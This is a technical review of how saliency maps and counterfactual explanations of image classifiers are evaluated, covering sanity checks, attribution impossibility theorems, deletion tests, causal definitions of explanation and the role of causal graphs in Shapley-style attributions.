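Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some saliency maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a classifier. They concluded that looking at a map is a poor way to judge it, and proposed two tests that became standard.

The first test replaces the classifier's learned weights with random ones. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the classifier learned. Adebayo and colleagues randomised an Inception network in 17 stages, from output to input. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation stayed the same throughout. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures.

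The second test used small networks trained on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the labels no longer had anything to do with its shape.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after many stages of randomisation, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their scores stayed similar. But when Adebayo and colleagues kept the plus and minus signs, the correlation between the old and new rankings fell to zero almost at once. They traced the outline to the factor (x_i − x′_i) in the formula, which equals the picture itself when the baseline is black, and a picture's shapes remain visible even after it is multiplied by random numbers.

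In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) had already objected to how an earlier workshop paper by some of the same researchers measured similarity. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and with a black baseline each of them scores zero for any network. Two maps that share so many zeros have a rank correlation near 1 regardless of the classifier. When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the other pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, roughly what they got by multiplying the digit by two sets of random numbers. They claimed only that the test had not shown the maps to be untrustworthy. The test did reveal a problem with the displayed pictures, though, since a person looking at a map that omits the scores' signs may well mistake the outline for an explanation.

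### Criticism and revision of the checks

Later critics agreed that a map should depend on the classifier but questioned what the checks measure. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that a digit is the only thing in its picture. A map for a random network may highlight the digit only because nothing else is there, and the same map would also be right for the trained network.

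They therefore designed tasks in which the maps for trained and untrained networks should differ. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first determined the label. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the untrained ones. Guided backpropagation therefore passed this test, and its earlier failure was at least partly due to the choice of pictures.

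Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more serious fault in the checks, because it affects the methods that passed. A common measure of the similarity between two maps is lowest, on average, when the maps are unrelated noise, so a method that ignored the classifier and returned fresh random dots each time would get an excellent score. Plain gradients of deep networks look like noise, so part of their success in the checks may come from that noise rather than from what the network learned.

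Binder and colleagues also showed that randomising from the output downwards leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the output can't respond to it before or after randomisation, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both times. When the team blurred regions of the picture in the order given by each map, guided backpropagation predicted the loss of output substantially better than plain or integrated gradients did. The randomisation checks had given the reverse ranking.

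Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, revised the test in two ways. One version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture before comparing, which removes some of the advantage of noisy methods. As expected, plain gradients did worse. The other version avoids comparing maps altogether. It randomises the whole network and measures how much the map's complexity rises:

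score = (complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before

Complexity here is the entropy of the map's scores, which is high when the scores are spread over many values. None of the ten methods was consistently best across the four combinations of network and dataset, and even after full randomisation none reached the theoretical limit for a completely random map.

The check remains in use, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a test of fidelity to the model. The check is best used to catch maps that ignore the classifier. The evidence doesn't support using it to rank the methods that pass, and passing is weak evidence that a map is faithful.

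### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2024) ask whether a person who sees only a feature's score can infer how the output would respond to a change in that feature. Their main theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients have both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

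An example with one feature shows the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be x = 1. Model A outputs x. Model B's output rises to 1.2 at x = 0.8 and then falls with slope −1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both. But raising x slightly above 1 raises A's output and lowers B's. The plain gradient at the input, which is +1 for A and −1 for B, distinguishes them.

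The theorem generalises this. Suppose someone uses the score to decide between two possible behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling. Let sensitivity be the chance of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity the chance of correctly ruling it out, each taken for the least favourable model. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves equality, so no rule based on the score can guarantee anything better than guessing.

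The theorem has two main conditions. The baseline must lie outside the range of changes in question, as a black image normally does, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the chosen behaviour near the input with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size generally meet the second condition. Linear models don't, and the scores are reliable for them. The theorem does not cover plain gradients or Grad-CAM, because they aren't complete.

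The theorem's guarantee concerns the worst-case model, and trained classifiers may not usually be that bad. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits, pictures of clothing, and small colour photographs. For each collection, they trained ten networks and used 20 images, sampling ten pixels at a time. They varied each pixel by up to 10% of its range in either direction and checked whether its score predicted the direction of the effect or whether the effect would be unusually large.

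Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients did much better than guessing on some tabular datasets, but they also came close to guessing on images. Results were similar when the range was varied from 1% to 50%. The plain gradient's guarantee is therefore of little practical use for single pixels, because it holds only for small enough changes and how small is not known in advance. However, one pixel rarely matters much to an image classifier, and people read saliency maps by region, so the results don't show that maps fail at that larger scale.

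*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels usually are. The proof relies on there being several equally good models that use different features. The theorem is therefore a stronger objection to treating one classifier's saliency map as a fact about the task than to using the map to explain that classifier.

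Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding exactly what to find out, then running the classifier on many altered inputs. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence on them more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, if the classifier's output can't change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

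### Recent tests on whole regions

Deletion tests evaluate saliency maps at the scale people read them. The tester removes parts of the picture, starting with the highest-scoring, and records the classifier's confidence after each step. The area under the confidence curve is small if the highest-scoring parts were the ones that mattered. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred picture and restores the parts in the same order, so a large area is better.

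The Bangla sign language study measured deletion and insertion on 200 test images. Removing pixels in Grad-CAM's order gave an area under the curve of 0.081, against 0.211 for a random order. Restoring them gave 0.888, against 0.605. Randomising the classifier's weights also made the maps lose their sharp focus. For this classifier, Grad-CAM located regions that affected the output.

How one removes part of a picture can change the verdict. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared seven saliency methods on a network that sorts breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". They replaced patches with extreme dark or bright values, replaced them with the scan's own minimum value, or used attention masking, which stops the network from processing the patch at all. These are some of the deletion scores, where lower is better:

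| Order of removal | Dark | Scan's minimum | Bright | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With dark patches, Grad-CAM looks hardly better than a random order, and HiResCAM, a variant that skips the averaging of gradients, looks slightly worse. With attention masking, both are clearly better than random. The results probably differ because the dark patches' extreme values make the scan so unlike the training data that the classifier's confidence collapses whichever patch is masked first. Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the soundest of the four.

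A map's appearance was again a poor guide to how well the method scored. For one malignant scan, every method designed to explain a particular label highlighted the lesion, although their deletion scores over the test set differed widely. Grad-CAM had one of the best scores but the most diffuse map. Its advantage depended on explaining a single label. Averaging its maps over the three labels worsened its deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random.

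The study used only 116 test scans, and the classifier was right on 57% of them. Low accuracy doesn't invalidate a test of faithfulness, since a map should reflect a bad classifier as accurately as a good one, but the ranking may not carry over to better networks. Together, the two studies are reasonable evidence that Grad-CAM can find influential regions, but neither tested plain or integrated gradients.

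### A correct map can still leave out the property

The tests so far check whether a map misrepresents the classifier. Some methods and uses do misrepresent it, particularly when someone reads an integrated gradient as a prediction of what changing a pixel would do. But as *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes, a map that misses the labelled object is not necessarily wrong, since the classifier may rely on the surroundings.

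Another complaint is that even a map with no errors shows where the evidence is but not what it is, as with the highlighted hairline of the "young" face. Suppose a region has two pixels, a and b. One classifier computes a + b, which measures brightness, and another computes a − b, which measures contrast. Their gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1). If the display drops the signs, as many do, the two maps are identical. Sundararajan and colleagues also merge the colour channels when they display their scores, so a viewer can't tell which colours mattered.

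Better displays would recover some of this information, but even a full list of signed scores for every pixel and colour doesn't name a concept such as "grey hair". Chang and colleagues call parts of images "a blunt tool for explanation" and suggest that higher-level variables might make better explanations. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address how inputs interact or what logic the network uses.

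A saliency map can also measure something other than what a person wants to know. In *DiffCAM*, Li, Zhao and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that predicts whether students will pass a language test from their reading and writing scores, and gives more weight to writing. It predicts that one student will fail, even though the student writes as well as the average student who passes. The gradient correctly ranks writing first, because the output is more sensitive to it. But the student's poor reading sets this case apart, and the model would have predicted a pass if the student had the reading score of a typical passing student.

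Gradients can measure the effect of a named property, at least for small changes. To find the effect of slightly greyer hair, one multiplies each pixel's gradient by the amount that pixel would change and adds up the results. The pixel changes must come from a source other than the classifier, which provides only the gradients.

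## The case for intervening on the classifier's own inputs

Defenders of the third position treat the classifier itself as the causal model and change its input pixels directly. They have no exogenous noise to infer, because every input is visible and the same image always gets the same label.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish the true features of an object from the numbers that someone enters into the algorithm. Normally the two agree, but an experimenter can change the numbers and leave the object alone. The only causal fact one needs is that the inputs cause the output. If f is the classifier, the expected output after setting some inputs is

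E[output | do(chosen inputs)] = average of f(chosen inputs, other inputs)

where the other inputs vary as they do in the data, without regard to the chosen ones.

They use a small example to show what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose a classifier receives two pixels, each 0 or 1, and its output equals the first. In the data the pixels always match, and half the pictures are (1, 1). For such a picture the output is 1, which is 1/2 above average, and SHAP divides that 1/2 between the pixels. If we learn the second pixel first and infer the first from it, the expected output rises from 1/2 to 1, and learning the first pixel afterwards adds nothing. In the opposite order the first pixel gets all the credit, so on average each gets 1/4. If we instead intervene to set the second pixel, the expected output never changes, so the first pixel scores 1/2 and the second scores 0. Only these scores describe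 the classifier correctly, because it ignores the second pixel.

To obtain them, however, we have to run the classifier on (1, 0) and (0, 1), pictures that never occur. If we tested only realistic pictures, we could not discover which pixel the classifier uses. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) calls the underlying distinction between a model's causal structure and the world's "crucial but easily overlooked".

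### Causes and explanations in a four-pixel classifier

In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) give this position a formal definition of explanation, drawn from the theory of actual causality, which deals with which particular events caused a particular outcome. In their causal model of a classifier, background conditions determine the pixels, and the pixels determine the output.

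We can adapt one of their examples to a classifier of four-pixel images, whose pixels A, B, C and D are each on or off. The classifier returns "lit" if at least one of A, B and C is on, regardless of D. In our image, A, C and D are on and B is off, so the label is "lit". Changing any single pixel leaves the label unchanged, which is the saturation problem again.

An actual cause of the label is a set of pixels that would have changed the label if their values had been different, provided that no smaller part of the set would have been enough. (The full definition also lets us hold other variables at their actual values, which matters only when variables affect one another.) Here the cause is A and C together, because we must switch both off to get "dark".

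An explanation is relative to a set K of pictures. Some pixel values explain the label if they meet four conditions:

1. Imposing the values on any picture in K produces the label.
2. In every picture in K that already has the values and the label, at least one of the pixels belongs to an actual cause of the label.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.
4. At least one picture in K has both the values and the label.

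Let K contain all 16 possible pictures. The cause consists of all the pixels among A, B and C that are on. "A is on" is an explanation because imposing it always gives "lit", and A belongs to the cause whenever it is on. "C is on" is another explanation, but "A and C are on" is not, because it includes more than is needed. In this picture, the cause is what we would have to change to lose the label, and an explanation is something that guarantees the label. Chockler and Halpern consider it natural for a picture to have several explanations. A cat's ears and nose may be enough for the label "cat", and so may its tail and hind paws.

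Few sets of pixels in a real photograph guarantee a label, so Chockler and Halpern also define partial explanations, which they measure with two probabilities. The first, α, is the probability that condition 2 holds in a picture that has the values and the label. The second, β, is the probability that imposing the values on a picture produces the label. Both are needed because β can be high even when α is 0. For example, imposing "D is on" gives "lit" in 14 of the 16 pictures, so β is 0.875 if all pictures are equally likely, but only because most pictures are lit anyway. α is 0 because D never belongs to a cause.

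Rare diseases are harder to handle because most brain scans show no tumour, so a single pixel can have high values of both α and β as an explanation of "no tumour". Chockler and Halpern would calculate the probabilities from patients with a suspected tumour and require both values to be very close to 1.

They also assume that pixels don't affect one another, but admit that this is generally untrue. The pixels below a cat's ear, for example, should show an eye. They want future explanations to take such links into account. The assumption is less of a problem for questions about the classifier, because an experimenter can replace the ear and leave the eye alone. It still matters when choosing K and its probabilities, which determine how much weight an eye without an ear gets.

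### Covering parts of a photograph

In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) work with one photograph and cover parts of it with a fixed value, because nobody can check every possible picture for a real classifier. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the label when everything else is covered. A complete explanation must also be necessary, meaning that covering it changes the label. Their algorithms build on the program ReX, which divides the picture into four parts, tests combinations of covered parts, then subdivides the parts that preserve the label. Finding all the explanations takes about six seconds per image for ResNet50, a widely used image network.

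For one photograph of a ladybug, a small patch was enough for the classifier to output "ladybug", but uncovering at most 20 more of the photograph's pixels changed the label to "eft", a young newt. For a washbasin, the classifier gave the sufficient patch the right label with a confidence of 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole photograph. Such a patch is sufficient only when the rest of the image is covered with one particular value. Condition 1 is much stronger, since it applies to every picture in K. The covering value is also as arbitrary as the baseline in integrated gradients.

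### Counterfactuals without a generator

Covering parts of a scan can show which pixels led to "tumour", but it works poorly for "no tumour", because an absence has no location. For those cases Kelly and colleagues, whose team includes Chockler and the philosopher Sander Beckers, build counterfactual images from the classifier's explanations of other scans. They first run ReX on all the training images that the classifier labels positive. Given a new image with a negative label, their algorithm then works as follows:

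1. Find the positive training image whose pixel values are closest to the new image.
2. List the distinct pixel values in that image's explanation.
3. Place a small rectangle on the new image, at the centre of where that explanation lies.
4. Move each pixel in the rectangle one step towards the nearest value on the list, and run the classifier.
5. If the label stays the same, take larger steps. Once the image is too far from the original, try a larger rectangle.
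6. When the label changes, smooth the edges of the altered area.

The algorithm involves no random choices and no further training, and a doctor can choose the location to test.

Kelly and colleagues tested existing classifiers on brain scans from 110 patients with low-grade tumours and on 1,250 photographs of skin lesions. They tried to flip every negative label, 560 for the scans and 277 for the skin images. A counterfactual counted as a success only if it changed the label and stayed within a set distance of the original. They used several distance measures, including LPIPS, which uses a trained network to approximate human judgements of similarity.

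The version that used complete explanations flipped the classifier's prediction for 85% of the brain scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and for 67% of the skin images within 0.48. At these short distances it did better than two generative methods, one using an adversarially trained generator and the other a diffusion model. At longer distances both generative methods flipped the prediction for more of the skin images, but often by replacing much of the picture.

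The adversarial generator's outputs support the complaint that using a generator to explain a classifier means explaining one black box with another. The outputs were much more alike than the original images, so the generator had apparently learned to turn every patient's image into nearly the same picture. Kelly and colleagues add that a shortcut in the classifier may have made this worse.

The success rates are weaker evidence, since the criterion rewards small edits and the algorithm is designed to make them. Neither competitor used a causal graph, so we can also learn little about deep SCMs from the comparison. Although Kelly and colleagues describe every change as traceable to a causal explanation, the algorithm keeps only the explanation's pixel values and discards their arrangement. If the label changes, we know that pixels with roughly those values in that place were enough to change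 it, but not that the classifier found the same pattern as in the diseased scan. The method also depends on having varied positive examples, and Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

### Unrealistic and adversarial edits

Covering part of a brain scan with a grey rectangle produces an image unlike anything in the training data. Chang and colleagues argue that a classifier's behaviour on such inputs is ill-defined, so explanations that rely on them are unsatisfactory. They instead use in-filling, in which a generator replaces the hidden part of a photograph with something that fits the rest, and search for the smallest visible region that keeps the classifier confident in its label. This combines saliency with counterfactual generation, since the search produces a saliency map by testing a counterfactual image at each step.

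Chang and colleagues scored each map by cropping the photograph to the highlighted area, enlarging the crop and running the classifier on it. The score is low when the classifier still gives a small crop the same label with high confidence. Maps made with their best generator scored −0.021, compared with 0.433 for Grad-CAM and between 0.728 and 0.836 for maps made by filling the hidden part with an average colour, a blur or random colours.

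But realistic filling can hide what the classifier uses. Suppose we keep only the second pixel in the two-pixel example. A perfect generator uses it to restore the first, so the output returns to 1 and the second pixel looks sufficient, even though the classifier ignores it.

Defenders of direct edits reply that a classifier computes a label for every array of numbers, and that its response to a strange array is as real as its response to any other. For this reason, Kelly and colleagues accept edits that don't look like disease. Kelly and Chockler add that training doesn't force a model to use cues that people understand.

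If an adversarial edit changes the label, the classifier's output depends on the edited pixels, at least near that picture. This is a good answer to the charge that such explanations are false. But *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) points out that a classifier's output can have small local irregularities that don't reflect how it responds to larger changes. A search for the smallest edit tends to find them because they are close by. Using a generator to keep the edited images realistic doesn't remove the irregularities on its own, because they occur among realistic images too. An adversarial edit can therefore accurately show the classifier's behaviour at one point and still be a poor guide to why it labels ordinary photographs as it does.

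### Guided search among realistic images

Several recent methods try to avoid these irregularities while still letting the classifier determine what changes. None of them uses a causal graph, and all need a generator or decoder, so the black-box objection applies to them too.

Bender and colleagues call a counterfactual faithful if the change is plausible in practice and the classifier responds strongly to it. Their method, Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), first trains a copy of the classifier whose output varies more smoothly. It then follows the copy's gradient through a diffusion model, which keeps the image realistic, until the original classifier's label changes. Further steps restore regions that didn't need to change and make the second counterfactual differ from the first.

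Bender and colleagues measure fidelity in two ways. The non-adversarial rate is the share of label changes that also occur in a separately trained copy of the classifier, although an adversarial edit that fools both classifiers would still count as non-adversarial. The dominant rate is more direct, but it requires knowing which feature the classifier mainly uses. It divides how often the counterfactuals change that feature by how often the feature really dominates.

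One test used synthetic pictures of a square and a classifier whose training data had led it to use the background's brightness instead of the square's. SCE changed every label, with a non-adversarial rate of 96.1% and a dominant rate of 103.9%. The three competing methods changed between 3% and 32% of the labels, with dominant rates of 0%, 7.4% and 36.7%, so they mostly missed what the classifier was using. Removing the diffusion model lowered SCE's non-adversarial rate to 41.4%. Without the smoothing, SCE changed only 2% of the labels. SCE needed both parts here, which supports the claim that realism alone is not enough.

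**Reflection in feature space.** Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, use the classifier's own features, the list of numbers z that its last layer receives. For two classes, the boundary between them is flat in this space, so one can reflect a point in it as in a mirror:

z(k) = z − 2k(w·z + b)w

Here w is a unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, and b sets the boundary's position. At k = 0.5 the point lies on the boundary, and at k = 1 it is the mirror image of the starting point, with the two classes' probabilities swapped. If the target class began at 12%, it ends at 88%. A trained decoder turns the points along this path into images.

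Chowdhury and colleagues consider a counterfactual faithful if it corresponds to the classifier's features and decision boundaries. They run the classifier on each counterfactual image and compare its confidence with the level they intended. The two differed by an average of 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points for digits, clothing and blood cells. The agreement is close, but they trained the decoder to produce it and report no such figures for competing methods.

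Chowdhury and colleagues also blurred the counterfactuals, expecting this to destroy adversarial patterns. About 99% of the digit counterfactuals made just past the decision boundary kept their new label, compared with 79% for the best competing generative method. But the blur test is unreliable, because on blood cells, 99% of the images from PGD, a standard way of making adversarial examples, also kept their new label. They describe their first blood-cell counterfactual as adversarial, although 99% of that group passed the test too.

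**Editing one direction at a time.** Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, work with foundation models, large networks whose general-purpose image features serve many different classifiers. Their method, DiDAE, takes a dictionary of directions in the feature space, some of which match recognisable properties such as blond hair. To make a counterfactual, it moves the image along one direction v:

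z′ = z + (c′ − c)v

where c is the image's present value on that direction and c′ is the highest or lowest value found in a validation set. A diffusion decoder then combines the new features with a stored code that carries the original's pose, layout and texture. The stored code plays much the same part as recovered noise in a deep SCM, but changing one property does not update its descendants.

This study sets three conditions for fidelity. The image must be realistic, similar images nearby must also get the new label, and the change must point in the direction to which the classifier responds most strongly. Nobody can check these directly for photographs, so Bender and colleagues again use the non-adversarial rate, together with a revised dominant rate that penalises changing the main feature too often as well as too rarely. They give most weight to a further measure, called gain, which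 tests usefulness. They retrain a biased classifier on the counterfactuals and calculate how much of its remaining error disappears:

gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

The two measures can disagree about which method is better:

| Test images | Non-adversarial rate, SCE | Non-adversarial rate, DiDAE | Gain, SCE | Gain, DiDAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic squares | 93.4% | 84.3% | 90.6% | 77.0% |
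| Faces, blond or not | 96.5% | 82.7% | 23.4% | 35.5% |
| Tissue samples, tumour or not | 78.9% | 61.7% | 22.2% | 35.0% |

On the face images, SCE often added unnatural-looking masks and textures that still changed the label in both copies of the classifier. DiDAE's edits more often looked like a real change of hair colour or sex, and they were more useful for retraining. DiDAE's lead on tissue samples is less certain, because its gain varied by about 10 points between runs and SCE had only one run.

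DiDAE can also search a large dictionary for the directions that a classifier uses. It counts a direction only if the finished picture changes the real classifier's label and measurably moves in the intended direction. For a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats, one direction changed the predicted label 309 times in feature space, but only four of those changes passed this check. A direction for water jets, a shortcut the researchers had planted, passed 92 times.

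In a classifier trained on ordinary photographs of freight and passenger cars, the search found a previously unreported shortcut, a view down a railway track. The classifier labelled some empty tracks "freight car". Retraining it on the search's counterfactuals raised its average accuracy across groups from 96.4% to 97.2%. Many of the edits rearranged the whole scene instead of just adding rails, so a single changed label doesn't establish that the track caused the change.

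## How the explanation depends on the causal graph

Editing one attribute of a photograph often changes others, and a causal graph determines which of those changes count as effects of the edited attribute. Suppose we make a face older and its hair turns grey. If age causes grey hair, the grey hair belongs in the counterfactual image, and its effect on the classifier's output is part of the effect of age. If age and grey hair are correlated in the dataset for some other reason, the hair should keep its original colour.

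### A gradient along a causal path

Causal counterfactuals and gradient saliency look like rivals, but one equation connects them. Suppose that the classifier's score S and the generator are both smooth. Let x(t) be the image that the SCM gives when the attribute has the value t and the noise stays the same. As t moves from a to a′, the image moves along a path, and

S(x(a′)) − S(x(a)) = ∫ₐᵃ′ Σ (∂S/∂x_i × dx_i/dt) dt

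where the sum runs over the pixels. This is the chain rule of calculus, added up along the path. The factor ∂S/∂x_i is the plain gradient, which comes from the classifier alone. The factor dx_i/dt is the rate at which pixel i changes as the attribute changes, including any change that comes through the attribute's descendants. It comes from the causal model and the generator.

Integrated gradients have the same form, except that their path is a straight line from a baseline to the image. Janzing and colleagues describe a theorem that any scoring method with completeness, linearity and two further properties is an average of methods that add up gradients along some path. A causal counterfactual therefore supplies a path for the gradient rather than replacing it, and every point on that path is the same digit or face with a different value of the attribute.

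Some attributes, such as glasses, have no intermediate values. The equation still holds for any smooth path between the two images, because the total depends only on the path's endpoints. However, each pixel's share of the total depends on the path taken.

The equation also shows where the error arises when the causal model is wrong. The path leads to the wrong image, so the explanation assigns a real change in output to the wrong attribute. The gradient is still correct at every image on the path, and anyone can reproduce the classifier's output on the final image.

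### Errors in the digit model

Take the digit with thickness 2 and brightness 7, in a collection where brightness = 2 × thickness + noise. A classifier gives each digit a score of 0.1 × brightness and ignores thickness, so this digit scores 0.7. What happens to the score under do(thickness = 3) depends on the causal model:

| Causal model | New brightness | New score | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
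| True model, slope 2 | 9 | 0.9 | +0.2 |
| Slope taken as 1 | 8 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| Arrow missing | 7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| True model, brightness held fixed | 7 | 0.7 | 0 |

The classifier is the same in every row, and its gradient with respect to brightness is always 0.1. In the true model, brightness rises by 2 for each unit of thickness, so each unit of thickness raises the classifier's output by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 through brightness.

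The mistaken slope is hard to notice from this digit alone. With a slope of 1, abduction gives a noise of 5 instead of 3, and the model still reproduces the digit exactly, since 2 + 5 = 7. Perfect reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the equation is right. The whole collection would reveal the error if nothing else links thickness to brightness.

The digit experiment of Pawlowski and colleagues shows the same problem with trained networks. Their model without the arrow from thickness to brightness reconstructed digits slightly better than the model with the correct graph, with an average error per pixel of 4.26 against 4.43. Yet its counterfactuals had nearly twice the error of the correct model's. The correct model was better at predicting brightness from thickness, with an average log-probability of −4.30 against −5.19. That difference shows that the two attributes are related but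 not which causes the other, because a model with the arrow reversed could represent the same relationship.

### Total and direct effects

The last two rows of the table have the same numbers for different reasons. One row leaves out the arrow, which misrepresents how the digits are generated. The other deliberately holds brightness fixed to measure how thickness affects the score apart from its effect on brightness. This direct effect is 0 here. The total effect, which includes the change in brightness that thickness causes, is 0.2. The difference, also 0.2, is the indirect effect through brightness.

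The classifier's output depends on thickness in the sense that this digit would have scored differently had its writer made thicker strokes. But the classifier does not respond to thickness itself, which is the kind of dependence Janzing and colleagues want to identify. Kelly and colleagues build the same reading into their method by treating the pixels as causally independent.

An auditor who looks only at total effects can also miss a feature that the classifier uses. Suppose another classifier's score is 0.1 × brightness − 0.2 × thickness. Our digit, with thickness 2 and brightness 7, scores 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Raising its thickness to 3 raises its brightness to 9, and the score is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 again. The total effect of thickness is zero because its direct effect of −0.2 cancels its indirect effect of 0.2 through brightness.

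Bjøru and colleagues nevertheless prefer total effects, and they have a good argument. They consider three graphs for a face classifier. In the first, youth affects the image without any intermediate attribute, so its whole effect is direct. In the second, part of the effect goes through grey hair and glasses. In the third, every visible sign of age is a separate attribute, so youth has no direct effect. The total effect is the same in all three graphs, but the direct effect ranges from the full total effect to zero, depending only on how many attributes the modeller chose to include.

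This shows that a direct effect has no definite meaning until we list what stays fixed. But the total effect depends on more than the classifier. If the digits' brightness rose by only 1 per unit of thickness, the total effect would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 without any change in the classifier. The direct effect is therefore more relevant to faithfulness, because it is closer to what the classifier itself does, while the total effect also reflects how the images are produced.

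### The same data with different graphs

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) shows how far the causal graph can change an explanation when the data and the model stay the same. It uses the Shapley value, the rule behind SHAP, which averages each feature's effect over every order in which the features can be switched on. In the paper's version, switching on a feature means intervening on it, so its descendants in the graph change too.

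Their example is a model that ignores one of two related features, much like our digit classifier. Suppose the average digit has thickness 1 and brightness 2, so it scores 0.2. Our digit scores 0.7, and the Shapley values divide the difference of 0.5 between its thickness and its brightness.

If thickness causes brightness, setting thickness to 2 raises the expected brightness to 4 and the expected score by 0.2. Setting brightness to 7 afterwards adds another 0.3. In the opposite order, brightness adds all 0.5 and thickness adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, thickness contributes 0.1 and brightness 0.4. If instead brightness causes thickness, or a hidden cause affects both, setting thickness does not change brightness. Thickness then contributes 0 and brightness 0.5, even though all three graphs can produce the same collection of digits.

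Heskes and colleagues object to explanations that include only direct effects, because these give no credit to a root cause, such as a genetic marker, that acts entirely through other features. They trained a model to predict daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., and compared two days in 2012 with temperatures of about 13°C, one in October and one in December. The model predicted similar numbers of rentals, 6,117 and 6,241. Explanations using only direct effects attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal values, which also include indirect effects, gave some credit to the season and so distinguished a cool October day from a mild December one.

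Most people would probably find that explanation more natural. But the bicycle model's output can depend on temperature in the same way on both days, and the additional information is about the weather.

Methods also differ in the order in which they switch features on. Some use only orders in which causes come before their effects, which in the digit example gives thickness 0.2 and brightness 0.3. Heskes and colleagues found that, under this restriction, adding an arrow that has no effect can still change the explanation. They consider a network that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is on. When the output is 1, each input has a Shapley value of 1/4. Adding an arrow of zero strength from one input to the other leaves the data and the network unchanged, but the values become 0 and 1/2. Averaging over every order avoids this.

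### True to the model or true to the data

A closely related dispute is over how to handle the inputs that an explanation leaves out. Janzing and colleagues vary them without regard to the kept inputs. The alternative is to infer them from the kept inputs, using correlations in the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither choice is right in general. They tested both on problems with different aims.

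Chen and colleagues tested a model that predicted whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value in two ways, one that ignored correlations between features and one that accounted for them. They then replaced the features with average values one at a time, starting at the top of each ranking. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking that ignored correlations. The other ranking gave credit to features that the model barely used, so replacing them did little to lower the predicted risk.

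In the other test, from biology, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The ranking that used correlations recovered more of the 40 genes because it gave credit to informative genes that the model had dropped. But training with a different penalty, which makes the model spread weight over correlated genes, also improved the ranking that ignored correlations. The problem was therefore at least partly in the original model, and a faithful explanation of that model should have shown that it dropped informative genes.

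Chen and colleagues also trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input to the model, yet the scores that used correlations gave it some importance. They point out that this could help detect a model that depends on a protected attribute through other features. They conclude that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI.

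Causal counterfactuals fit neither side exactly, because they use facts about the world, as correlation-based scores do, but let a change spread only from causes to effects. Suppose a classifier scores thickness and ignores brightness. A correlation-based score gives brightness some credit, because bright digits tend to be thick. The causal counterfactual under do(brightness = 9) doesn't change thickness, so the classifier's score stays the same. This is an advantage, but it depends on the graph having the arrow between thickness and brightness in the right direction.

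The choice is still disputed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls it "often the most consequential modelling choice" in this family of methods and reports the familiar objection about unrealistic inputs. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes splitting each score into parts due to the model and to the links between features. For causal counterfactuals, reporting direct and indirect effects separately would serve the same purpose.

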